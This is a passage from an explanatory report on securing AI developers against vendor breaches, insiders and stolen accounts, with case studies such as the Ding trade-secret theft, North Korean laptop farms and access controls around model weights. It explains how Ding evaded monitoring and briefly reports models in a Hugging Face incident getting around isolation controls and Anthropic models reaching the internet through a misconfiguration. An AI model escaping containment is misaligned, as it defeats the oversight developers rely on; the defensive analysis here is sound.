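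Better screening can catch a false name or a relevant criminal record, but not a person with a clean record who needs money. It is also expensive at this scale, so it makes sense to first limit what most workers can do. For example, a worker who only chooses between two prepared answers can't ask the model for anything. Developers still need some workers to hold open-ended conversations with the model, because these reveal problems the developers hadn't thought of, and they can reserve careful screening for those workers.

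In its previous risk report, in February, Anthropic overlooked the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since lowered its assessment of how safe its models were that month. A complete list of vendors is the obvious first step, because nobody will put controls on a vendor they have forgotten.

### A procedure, worked through for one vendor

Suppose a developer hires Fernhill, a fictional labelling firm, for six months. Fernhill will supply 1,200 raters, who will compare answers from two released models, and 12 testers, who will try to make an unreleased model misbehave while some of its safeguards are off.

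#### Ranking by reach

The developer should rank each vendor by what an intruder could reach if they gained all of the vendor's access. Contract price is a poor guide, since a cheap analytics tool may hold every customer's email address. The last column below gives illustrative targets for how quickly the developer should be able to cut off the vendor's access.

| Rank | What an intruder could reach | Typical vendor | Time to cut off |
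|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreleased models, models without safeguards, weights or internal code | Outside evaluator | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Customer data, or enough use of a released model to help train a rival | Labelling firm | 1 hour |
| 3 | Contact details or usage statistics | Analytics supplier | 1 day |
| 4 | Nothing that isn't already public | Office caterer | Not needed |

Someone has to look inside the data before ranking access to it. Fireworks' key to Cursor's storage opened only old coding sessions, which might have put it at rank 2, but those sessions contained credentials, which moved it to rank 1.

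Fernhill's raters are at rank 2 and its testers are at rank 1, so the developer treats the two groups as if they worked for separate vendors. Otherwise it would have to apply the strictest rules to all 1,212 people or, more likely, would end up applying the looser rules to the testers.

#### Accounts for named people

Every rater and tester gets their own account, and Fernhill agrees that nobody will share one. Removing accounts when people leave is harder, because labelling firms tend to have high turnover. Suppose 60 of Fernhill's raters leave each month, or about two a day. If Fernhill emails a list of leavers every two weeks and the developer acts on it straight away, up to 28 former raters will still be able to log in just before each list arrives. If the developer's sign-in system instead updates directly from Fernhill's staff records each night, the number falls to about two.

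Okta requires its important suppliers to support this kind of automatic removal, along with a central sign-in. It says attackers often get in through the accounts of people who left but whose access was only partly removed, or through old service accounts with no clear owner. Automatic removal works only if Fernhill keeps its staff records up to date, so the developer should also suspend any account unused for two weeks.

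#### Limits by model, network and date

Fernhill's rating platform needs a key to call the two models. The developer issues one that works only for those models and only from the platform's four servers. It expires after 30 days unless the project's manager renews it, so a forgotten key won't keep working.

A daily cap on requests takes more thought, because an attacker can use the room it leaves for busy days. If 1,200 raters each send about 60 prompts a day, the platform sends about 72,000. A cap of 90,000 would leave 18,000 unused requests on an ordinary day, and an attacker in control of the platform could use them to collect 10,000 transcripts before the evening.

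A per-person limit is much tighter. With a cap of 120 prompts a day, a thief with one rater's account would need 84 days to send 10,000, even if the rater sent none. The developer has to count the prompts itself, because an attacker who controls Fernhill's platform could switch off any limit the platform enforces. Raters therefore sign in through the developer's system, and each request carries a short-lived token that identifies the rater.

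An attacker on the platform could still spread requests across hundreds of signed-in raters, and no limit that lets 1,200 people work normally will prevent this. The developer therefore also compares each day's total requests with the number of ratings Fernhill delivers, since requests that produce no ratings need an explanation.

The 12 testers get stricter terms. They work on laptops that the developer owns and manages, and their accounts give them access only to the one unreleased model. Their access ends after six weeks, when the test is due to finish. Supplying the laptops might cost $20,000, which is reasonable for 12 people, but doing the same for the 1,200 raters would cost about $2 million.

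#### Terms to agree before signing

The developer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should settle screening, logging and notice then.

Fernhill checks the identity and work history of every rater. At $40 a check, screening the first 1,200 raters costs $48,000, and screening replacements for the 60 who leave each month adds $14,400 over six months. The developer interviews the 12 testers itself and can turn any of them down. It also checks a sample of Fernhill's screening records, because Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can be wrong for a long time about what its vendors do.

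Fernhill sends its records of sign-ins and administrator actions to the developer every hour. The developer can then investigate a problem without asking Fernhill's permission, and an intruder who deletes the records at Fernhill can't delete the developer's copies. The two companies also agree in the contract which of them monitors each system they share.

Notice is where the real cases went worst. Many contracts start the clock when a vendor confirms a breach, which can take weeks. Fernhill has to call the developer's security team within 24 hours of suspecting one. The call should cover

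- which of the developer's credentials the intruder may have,
- which of its data Fernhill was holding, including anything it should have deleted, and
- when Fernhill last knew its systems were clean.

Even 24 hours might have been too slow for Uber, so Fernhill also agrees to disable every credential for the developer's systems as soon as it suspects trouble, before it knows which clients are affected. Vendors worry that an early warning will look like an admission of fault, so the contract should say that it isn't one. It should also say that the developer will pay for work lost to a false alarm, since that costs much less than finding out late about a real breach.

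Finally, Fernhill lists the companies it relies on, such as its cloud host, and gets the same promise of notice from them. A small vendor may not be able to get that promise from a large cloud provider, but the developer should at least know the provider's name so that it can act when it reads about a breach in the news.

#### Rehearsing the cut-off

Cutting off a vendor can be hard because its access can be spread over sign-in accounts, open sessions, keys, OAuth grants and shared storage, with a different team in charge of each. The developer should practise when there is no incident, and judge the exercise by whether the vendor's account still works, not by whether every team has completed its checklist.

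In Fernhill's case, the developer picks 50 raters and two testers and warns Fernhill's manager that they will lose an hour. The security lead gives the order at ten o'clock, and sign-ins stop within five minutes. But one rater who was already signed in can still use a model at 10.40, because nobody revoked the open sessions. The team then finds that a storage key from a pilot project last year still works. The key predates the 30-day rule, and the only engineer who knows how to revoke it is on holiday. The team takes over three hours to shut off all access.

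The team writes a script that revokes sessions and keys together, and the team also gives a second engineer the necessary rights. In the next drill, the testers lose access in 9 minutes and the raters in 25, both within the targets. Stopping work for 50 people costs perhaps $1,000 each time, compared with $24,000 for all 1,200.

A drill also shows what the developer can't do without the vendor. If the next model can't launch without Fernhill's ratings, managers will hesitate to cut Fernhill off on suspicion alone. Keeping a second labelling firm ready by giving it a small share of the work makes that decision easier, but it adds another vendor to secure. Cursor was able to move all its model traffic away from Fireworks. As a precaution, it also switched off more of its own services than the evidence called for, which disrupted some features. A company that knows exactly what each credential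 gives access to can shut down less.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators need more access than the minimum recommended for vendors, because an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show can do little more than confirm the developer's own account.

No one testing Anthropic's models through a public API could have discovered the weak screening of feedback workers, because the problem was in how vendors hired people and how Anthropic handled their traffic. Anthropic missed it for eleven months and left it out of a published risk report. It now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. An outsider who could read internal documents and question staff might have found this one sooner, and would have had less reason to play it down.

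Developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would have assessors inside the company, each within an agreed scope.

Someone who steals an embedded evaluator's session token could read whatever the evaluator can, which may include unpublished safety problems and details of the developer's defences. Evaluators are often small organisations without large security teams. METR also works with both companies, so an intruder on one METR laptop might reach the secrets of two competitors. The API key that METR lost in March gave access only to public models, but an embedded evaluator's access has to be broader.

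Still, the risks are manageable, mainly because so few people are involved. A developer can afford strict controls for six evaluators that would be far too expensive for 50,000 feedback workers. Giving six more people wide access also adds little to the risk the developer already faces from its own much larger staff. The case for embedded evaluators is therefore strong as long as the developer takes the following precautions.

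Evaluators should work on the developer's laptops and inside its systems, and keep no internal documents on their own organisation's computers. Another breach at METR would then not expose Anthropic's files. An organisation that assesses two developers should assign different people to each, or at least use separate devices and accounts for each. This also reassures developers that evaluators won't accidentally carry secrets to a competitor.

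A developer can let evaluators read a wide range of documents without giving them access to the weights. Some tests do need the weights, such as those that examine what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. For these, evaluators can send their code to the developer's cluster, run it there and take away only the results, which are normally tiny compared with the weights. One person from each side can check the results before they leave. This slows research down and lets the developer's staff see which tests the evaluators are running, but it means few people could copy the weights.

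Developers also need to inspect the test environment of any evaluator who runs models with safeguards off. The 2026 incidents at Irregular, a testing firm that more than one developer uses, are a reason to check an evaluator's equipment as carefully as its staff.

Security and independence conflict most directly over monitoring. The developer needs a log of what each evaluator opens, because a thief might be using the account. But managers who can read that log can also see what the evaluators are investigating and prepare their answers. One solution is to let only a few security staff see the log, and only after an alert or with the evaluating organisation's agreement. The evaluators should get a copy, so they can spot activity that wasn't theirs and notice if anyone has been following their work.

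The developer must also be able to suspend an evaluator's account immediately, as it would anyone else's. It could abuse this power by inventing a security concern when an evaluator is close to finding something embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell that the concern was invented. A good agreement lets the developer suspend the account without asking permission, but requires it to explain why within a day and to provide a clean laptop and a new account within, say, two working days. Evaluators should be free to publish how often their accounts were suspended and how long each suspension lasted.

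Publishing a report that describes an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, so the developer can fairly ask for cuts. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't block their publication. Evaluators can make redaction safer by stating how much the developer removed and whether the missing material would change their conclusions. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the passage should appear in full.

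## Employees and recruits who mean harm

Passkeys, expiring tokens and vendor limits mostly stop strangers using someone else's access. They do much less to stop an employee who misuses their own access, or a recruit who lied to get the job. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose prosecution produced a detailed record of what he took and how long Google needed to notice.

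### How Linwei Ding copied Google's designs

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models, and his job gave him access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

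He copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google monitored certain data transfers, but making new PDFs helped him avoid immediate detection. He also averaged only about three files a day, so a limit on the volume of data leaving the network would probably not have caught him.

Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and attended Rongshu's investor meetings. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company there, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

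Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work at Google, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the files he had uploaded earlier. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. His resignation email is dated 26 December, so he downloaded the material after signing the statement.

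Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the old uploads. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at his US office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

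| Google's check | How Ding got past it | What could have caught him sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of data transfers | He pasted text into notes and uploaded PDFs | Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts |
| Badge records | A colleague scanned his badge | Comparing scans with camera footage when an employee is under investigation |
| A ban on conflicting outside work | He didn't declare his Chinese companies | Yearly declarations, checked against public company records |
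| A signed statement that he had deleted the files | He lied | Searching his upload history the same day |

The last of these was the worst failure, because by 8 December Google had a reason to search the logs and the logs to search. If it had searched them that day, it could have cut off his access three weeks sooner and perhaps involved the FBI before he made another copy. The search would not have undone the theft, since the files were already in his personal account.

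The prosecution and defence disagreed about how many of Ding's colleagues could have done the same. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports his lawyers' claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. They also called the company's confidentiality labels incoherent. The jury convicted him anyway, so it must have accepted that Google took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. That legal test is much easier to pass than least privilege. If the defence's figure is right, thorough screening of everyone who could read the files was never feasible.

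In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge, who wrote that the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The main copying had ended months earlier.

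On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also lists nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

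The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with far more security staff than most AI developers. A competent spy would presumably do better, and a sentence of under a year is unlikely to deter one.

### xAI's claims against former staff

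Employees who move to a rival are a more common worry than employees who found a company abroad, and much harder to act on. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI. xAI won a temporary injunction that stopped Li from accepting a job at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to Ars Technica's *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*. A temporary injunction is not a finding that he stole anything, and the claims against him remain allegations.

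xAI then sued OpenAI too, and lost. Judge Rita Lin found in February 2026 that xAI had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" but to no misconduct by OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. She dismissed an amended version for good in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Lin also worried about the effect on ordinary hiring. If asking about past projects counted as inducing theft, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", she wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

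A developer can't count on the courts to recover information that a departing employee takes to a competitor, particularly if the employee remembers it rather than copying it. It has a better chance of stopping employees from taking files, and of having logs to prove the files were taken if that fails.

### Remote workers with false identities

Ding and Li used their real names, but North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers into remote jobs abroad under other people's names, mainly to earn foreign currency. A typical worker applies with a stolen or borrowed American identity. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper plugs it in alongside dozens of others and installs software that lets the worker control it from overseas. The connection then appears to the employer to come from an ordinary American home.

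In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran one of these "laptop farms" in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to prosecutors, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. A month earlier, US authorities announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. A UN expert panel estimated in 2024 that these workers earn North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year.

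Most of these workers seem to want the salary, and a developer might employ one for months without losing anything else. But a worker paid by a sanctioned state has good reason to take more, given the chance. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it. Prosecutors said that in one case announced that June, someone overseas used a worker's laptop to open export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that makes AI equipment. Mandiant found that such workers went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, which is ample time to steal code or open restricted files at an AI developer.

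### Checks from hiring to departure

#### Proving who the recruit is

The North Korean scheme depends on nobody from the company meeting the recruit in person. A background check doesn't help much, because the stolen identity belongs to a real person with a clean record. A video interview helps more, but a stand-in can take it, and software can now alter a face convincingly.

The strongest check is to have every remote recruit collect their laptop and hardware key in person, where someone checks that they match their identity document and a recording of their interview. Travel might cost $1,000, which is very little compared with an engineer's salary. If travel is impossible, the company can use a notary or a partner's office near the recruit. If a delivery address doesn't match the recruit's documents, the company should find out why before posting a laptop there. Contractors and vendors'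 staff need the same check, but the vendor has to carry it out.

#### Matching the screening to the access

The company should check everyone's identity, past employment and qualifications. People who will work with unreleased models or training code should face further checks, including calls to former managers on numbers the company finds itself and a declaration of outside business interests. The most intrusive questions, such as those about debts or foreign contacts, make sense only for the few dozen people who can access model weights or change other people's permissions.

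Grading the checks saves money. It also keeps them fair, because the company has to explain what risk each question addresses. In the US, an employer must get an applicant's written permission before buying a background report, and must show them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then correct mistakes, which are common when names are similar.

#### Reviewing access when roles change

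Martin and Mercer (2025) note in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a comparison of human and AI insiders, that most known insiders turn against their employer after joining and typically gain access beyond what their role gave them. Ding fits the first finding, having worked at Google for three years before he started copying files. Screening at hiring can't identify people who only later decide to do harm.

When an engineer screened for work on a billing system moves to the team that trains models, the company should complete the stricter checks before it grants the new access, and remove the billing permissions the same week. Managers usually remember to request new access, because the engineer can't work without it. Nobody complains about old permissions, so the system should remove them automatically unless a manager asks to keep them. It is also worth asking employees to declare outside work each year.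 Ding would probably have lied, but a company can check declarations against business registers and conference programmes, and a false answer gives it grounds to act before anyone has proved a theft.

#### Removing access on departure

Ding gave notice on 26 December and kept his network access until Google learned about the conference three days later. Otherwise he might have kept it until his last day, 5 January. A safer rule is to remove access to weights, unreleased models and sensitive designs on the day an employee resigns, but let them keep email and whatever they need to hand over their work. If the company does this to everyone who resigns, it doesn't imply that it suspects any of them.

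On the same day, the security team should review the leaver's uploads and downloads. Many companies check the last 90 days. In Ding's case, a 90-day check would have caught the uploads of 2 December but missed the 1,000 files, which he had finished uploading almost eight months earlier. For people with sensitive access, the company should keep at least two years of transfer logs and search them all.

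Closing a departing employee's own account is easy, but they may also have created API keys, know a shared password or own an AI agent that keeps running after they leave. In a 2005 study of 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders, the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University found that fewer than half of the insiders still had authorised access when they attacked. An up-to-date inventory of identities lets the security team find and reassign whatever the employee owned.

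#### Confidential ways to report

The colleague who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked them to. Bloomberg Law describes this person as one of Ding's former interns, who may have found it awkward to refuse or report him. Junior employees need someone other than the requester to ask about such requests, and they need to know that a harmless question won't start an investigation.

According to Martin and Mercer, insiders whom a hostile state recruits and directs can do the most harm. An agent of such a state may threaten an employee's relatives abroad, or start with a well-paid consulting offer and ask for files only later. An employee who expects to lose their job or visa for admitting to the contact will keep quiet. The company should promise that an early report will never count against the employee, and have a lawyer and a security specialist ready to help both the employee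 and their family. It may also need to move the employee off sensitive work for a while, with no loss of pay.

### Warning signs point mostly at innocent people

The 2005 study found that most of the saboteurs had behaved in a worrying way at work beforehand, often after a dispute or a dismissal. The study looked only at people already known to be guilty, so it does not show how well a company could find insiders by looking for angry employees. Measuring how well anger predicts sabotage would also require counting the angry employees who never harmed anyone.

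Searching the staff for warning signs, such as money trouble or open resentment, would flag mostly innocent people. As a rough example, a developer might have 3,000 employees, three of whom are planning a theft. If two of the three show a warning sign, and so do 5% of the honest staff, the developer would flag about 152 people, 150 of them innocent. Even if only 1% of honest staff showed a sign, it would still flag about 30 innocent people to find the same two would-be thieves.

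Known cases also give a skewed picture of insiders because companies catch the clumsy ones. Martin and Mercer say that planting a hostile recruit is less common than turning an existing employee, but a skilled plant may never be discovered. They also concede that the evidence for many personnel security practices is limited. Companies can't test screening in a controlled trial, because that would mean leaving some staff unscreened and then finding out how many were spies.

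Warning signs are still useful for deciding where to look, as long as checking takes little effort and does no harm. An employee with obvious money trouble might welcome a confidential loan. How people handle files is better evidence than their mood or travel, and behavioural alerts can detect some of this. Many engineers spend months abroad with family, but very few convert confidential designs to PDFs and upload them to a personal account.

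### How far vetting should go

Governments check the finances, foreign contacts and past conduct of people who handle military secrets, and repeat the checks for as long as those people hold a clearance. Some security specialists want similar screening at AI developers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities in an agenda based on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, though those experts did not rank it among the ten most important items.

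The best argument for government involvement is that governments can check things companies can't. A company has no lawful way to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, and it often can't confirm records from another country. Gekker and colleagues point out that a few private laboratories face state threats that no company can handle alone. Clearance holders in the US must also report foreign travel and business interests. If Ding had been under that duty, failing to report his five months in China and his two companies would itself have been a violation.

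Security clearances sometimes fail, though. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to the Soviet Union. Getting one can also take many months, and a researcher with several job offers will accept another one in that time.

Of the harms that measures against insiders can cause, discrimination is the one developers are most likely to underestimate. Judge Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The Justice Department dropped its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. US law generally forbids private employers to reject people because of their national origin, with narrow exceptions for some national security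 work.

Filtering by nationality would also be poor security. The North Korean workers passed as Americans, and Chapman, who helped them, was American. The filter would also exclude a large share of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the US. If a developer lost even a quarter of its Chinese-educated researchers to a foreign rival, the rival might gain more knowledge than it could by theft.

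Stricter vetting can also silence people who have something important to report. An employee who copies documents to show a regulator that a model is unsafe looks the same in the logs as one who copies them for a competitor. US law protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, but few engineers know this, and a manager could still use a security review to punish a whistleblower. The people who investigate suspected insiders should therefore report to someone outside the management chain that a whistleblower might embarrass. The company should tell staff plainly which disclosures are protected.

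Mistrust is harder to measure. If admitting to a debt or to being approached by a foreign agent can end a career, employees hide these things, which makes them easier to blackmail. Martin and Mercer write that personnel security is meant to build trust as well as reduce risk.

On balance, clearance-like vetting is justified for the small group who can copy weights or override other controls, provided that it judges people by their conduct rather than their origin and lets them appeal. Extending it to thousands of staff would multiply all its drawbacks and still miss someone like Ding as he was in 2019. For everyone else, technical limits such as two-party approval do more good, and they apply equally to people of every nationality.

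### Which insiders Anthropic promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the security requirements for its models. Since an update on 14 May 2025, the policy's ASL-3 Security Standard has required controls against "basic insider risk", which comes from insiders without access to the systems that process model weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated insider risk", which comes from insiders who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. It also excludes insiders compromised by a state. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders.

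The terms "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading because they describe a person's access, not their skill. A careless junior engineer who can log in to the right cluster counts as sophisticated, even though a trained spy in the finance department counts as basic.

A dispute began in November 2025 over whether the exclusion for insiders covers people at the companies that host Claude. The standard lists "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it should stop. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres and also develop their own models. A critic argued that a senior executive at any of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines, and that a competent team could then extract the weights. If so, Anthropic was breaking its own policy, unless data centre staff count as Anthropic's insiders. None of the several people the critic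 had asked interpreted "insiders" that way.

Anthropic's staff gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Its deputy head of information security said that ASL-3 protections extend to every cloud environment without exceptions, but added that the May update dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Another employee said that "insider" naturally includes a partner's staff with authorised access, as it does in guidance from the US agency CISA. The same employee, however, had taken "sophisticated" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy refers to systems instead.

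That difference determines whether the promise covers a technician who may open a server rack but has no permission to read what is on it. The policy's literal wording excludes the technician, because they have access to a system that processes weights. If the employee's reading is right, the promise covers the technician, and Anthropic has to show that they couldn't get the weights out.

The two sides also disagreed about whether it was technically possible. One defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which give Amazon's own staff no way to read customer data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic itself has published a list of hardware measures that most data centres haven't adopted.

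The critic has the better case on the wording, because a policy that names corporate spies should be explicit if it excludes the ones best placed to succeed, but Anthropic has the better case on likelihood. An executive who ordered such a theft would risk prison and the company's whole cloud business. Even the critic estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. One of the Anthropic employees promised to push for clearer wording.

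Another objection from the same discussion applies to far more attackers. Criminal groups, which the standard is meant to stop, often get in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee can reach the weights, the criminals gain the same access as a sophisticated insider. A developer that can't defend against such an insider is therefore poorly protected against anyone who steals that employee's session token.

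## Limiting the harm when an account is already hostile

The purpose of assuming breach is to decide in advance how much criminals could do with an employee's account if they took it over. This approach is based on the claim that attackers will probably take over some account eventually. That claim is worth checking, because the approach costs more than a good sign-in system and slows down honest people's work.

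### The chance of at least one hostile account

Suppose a company has n accounts, and attackers have the same probability p of taking over each one in a year, independently of the others. Each account stays safe for the year with probability 1 − p, and all n stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that attackers take over at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance for each account | 50 accounts | 5,000 accounts |
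|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 39% |

A company with a few hundred employees can easily have 5,000 accounts, because machine identities count too. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, about five would be compromised annually. That rate is only illustrative, since nobody publishes a reliable one for AI developers. A company that has never found a compromised account may have a lower rate, or may have missed some.

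Better sign-in might make each account ten times safer, which would lower the yearly chance of a breach among 5,000 accounts from 99% to 39%. If the company instead left sign-in alone but let only 50 accounts reach the model weights, the yearly chance that a hostile account could reach them would be 5%. Matching that through sign-in alone would mean making every account about a hundred times safer. It is usually easier to take access away from the 4,950 accounts that don't need it. But 5% a year is still too high for something this valuable, because it adds up to 39% over ten years.

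In reality, accounts aren't independent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that attackers can take over the 5,000 accounts only through a flaw in the company's sign-in system, which they have a 0.1% chance of finding each year. Each account is as safe as before. The chance of losing at least one falls from 99% to 0.1%, but attackers who succeed get all 5,000, so the average loss is still five accounts a year. Shared weaknesses therefore make breaches less frequent but much larger, and they can defeat any safeguard that relies on a second account not being compromised.

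Attackers also use one account to get into another. In the October attack on LiteLLM, they used a leaked key to get the owner's token, then used that to get two engineers' tokens. Microsoft warns in its guidance on privileged access that attackers who take over management and security systems can immediately use them against a company's most critical systems. An attacker with an administrator's account could reach the weights by resetting the passkeys of the 50 people who can open them, installing software on those people's laptops or editing the permission lists. If 100 administrators can do any of these things, 150 accounts offer a way to the weights, and the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is 14%.

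The formula therefore doesn't prove that a breach is nearly certain, but it does show that a developer shouldn't count on avoiding one.

### From trusted networks to checking every request

Companies used to put most of their protection at the edge of the office network. Anyone in the building, or connected to the network remotely, could open many internal systems with few further checks. An attacker who got control of one office computer could do the same.

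In 2009, attackers operating from China broke into Google and stole some of its intellectual property. Google responded with a project called BeyondCorp, which its engineers described in a series of papers from 2014. The company stopped treating its office network as special, so an employee in a Google office went through the same checks as one in a café. The analyst John Kindervag had popularised the name "zero trust" for this approach in 2010. In 2020 the US standards agency NIST published a general description, Special Publication 800-207, which advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already on their network.

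In NIST's design, a gate stands in front of each system, and a separate program called the policy engine tells the gate whether to let a request through. Suppose a researcher wants to open the test results for an unreleased model. The policy engine checks

- her identity, meaning whether she signed in properly and whether her account has permission for this project,
- her device, meaning whether the company issued the laptop and whether its software is up to date, and
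- the context, such as where the request comes from, how long ago she signed in and how sensitive the results are.

If every check passes, the gate grants access only to those results. The gate refuses the same request if a thief sends it with her session token from an unregistered computer, even though the account is valid.

A thief who controls an employee's laptop during working hours will pass all three checks, and so will a dishonest employee. Google had been using BeyondCorp for years when Linwei Ding copied its chip designs using his own account and work laptop. The policy engine is also a shared weakness of the kind described above, because anyone who controls it can approve any request. NIST lists this among the main threats to the design. Zero trust makes stolen access work in fewer places, but the developer still has to limit what an approved request can do.

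### What stands between an account and the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sorts attacks on the company's model weights into six groups. Four cover getting in, and the other two cover an attacker already inside who tries to gain more permissions or get data out. The controls below mostly deal with attackers at that later stage.

The simplest way to limit the harm is to give few accounts access, and only while they need it. If 50 people sometimes work with the weights but only five have permission at any moment, a thief who steals one of the 50 tokens has a one in ten chance of being able to open the files immediately. Programs are harder to restrict, because every server that runs the model for customers has to load the weights into memory, and nobody can approve each restart by hand. A developer can instead stop people from signing in to those servers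 and let only reviewed software load the model.

Separate networks make it harder for an attacker to move from a less sensitive system to the weights. Staff email, research computers and weight storage can each have their own network, with only a few monitored connections between them. Those connections are where the isolation can fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models in the Hugging Face incident got around controls meant to isolate them, and a wrong setting at an outside evaluator let Anthropic's models reach the internet. A developer should keep a list of every connection between its networks and try to get through each one, because a network diagram shows the intended design, which may differ from the actual setup.

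An allowlist makes a computer refuse to run any program that isn't on an approved list. The computer checks each program's signature or checksum, so renaming a malicious program doesn't get it past the check. Anthropic says only that allowlisting on staff devices, together with detection software, blocks less sophisticated malware. AI researchers need Python, and once Python is on the list, it will run any script they download. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, for example, were Python packages. Allowlists work better on machines that store model weights, because those machines run few programs and seldom need new ones.

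Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to re-authenticate every hour, so a thief who copies a token can use it for an hour at most. That is plenty of time to read a secret document, but it may not be enough to copy a large model if outbound transfers are slow.

The last control before the model weights is two-party approval. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the same rule covers some other sensitive resources.

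The approval rule has to cover code changes as well, or an engineer could edit the program that enforces it. Anthropic requires signed changes in the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, and additional reviews for some of those changes. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. That saves time, but if Claude also wrote the change, the writer and the reviewer may miss the same mistake.

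### When a second approval adds nothing

A developer should not let people choose who approves their requests, because that makes two-party approval much weaker. Suppose one employee in a thousand would help to steal the weights, and that dishonesty is independent. The chance that two particular people would both help is one in a million. But a thief who can choose among 49 possible approvers needs only one of them to be dishonest, and the chance of that is about 5%. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance is 0.1%. The system can pick from the colleagues who know the project well enough to judge the reason given.

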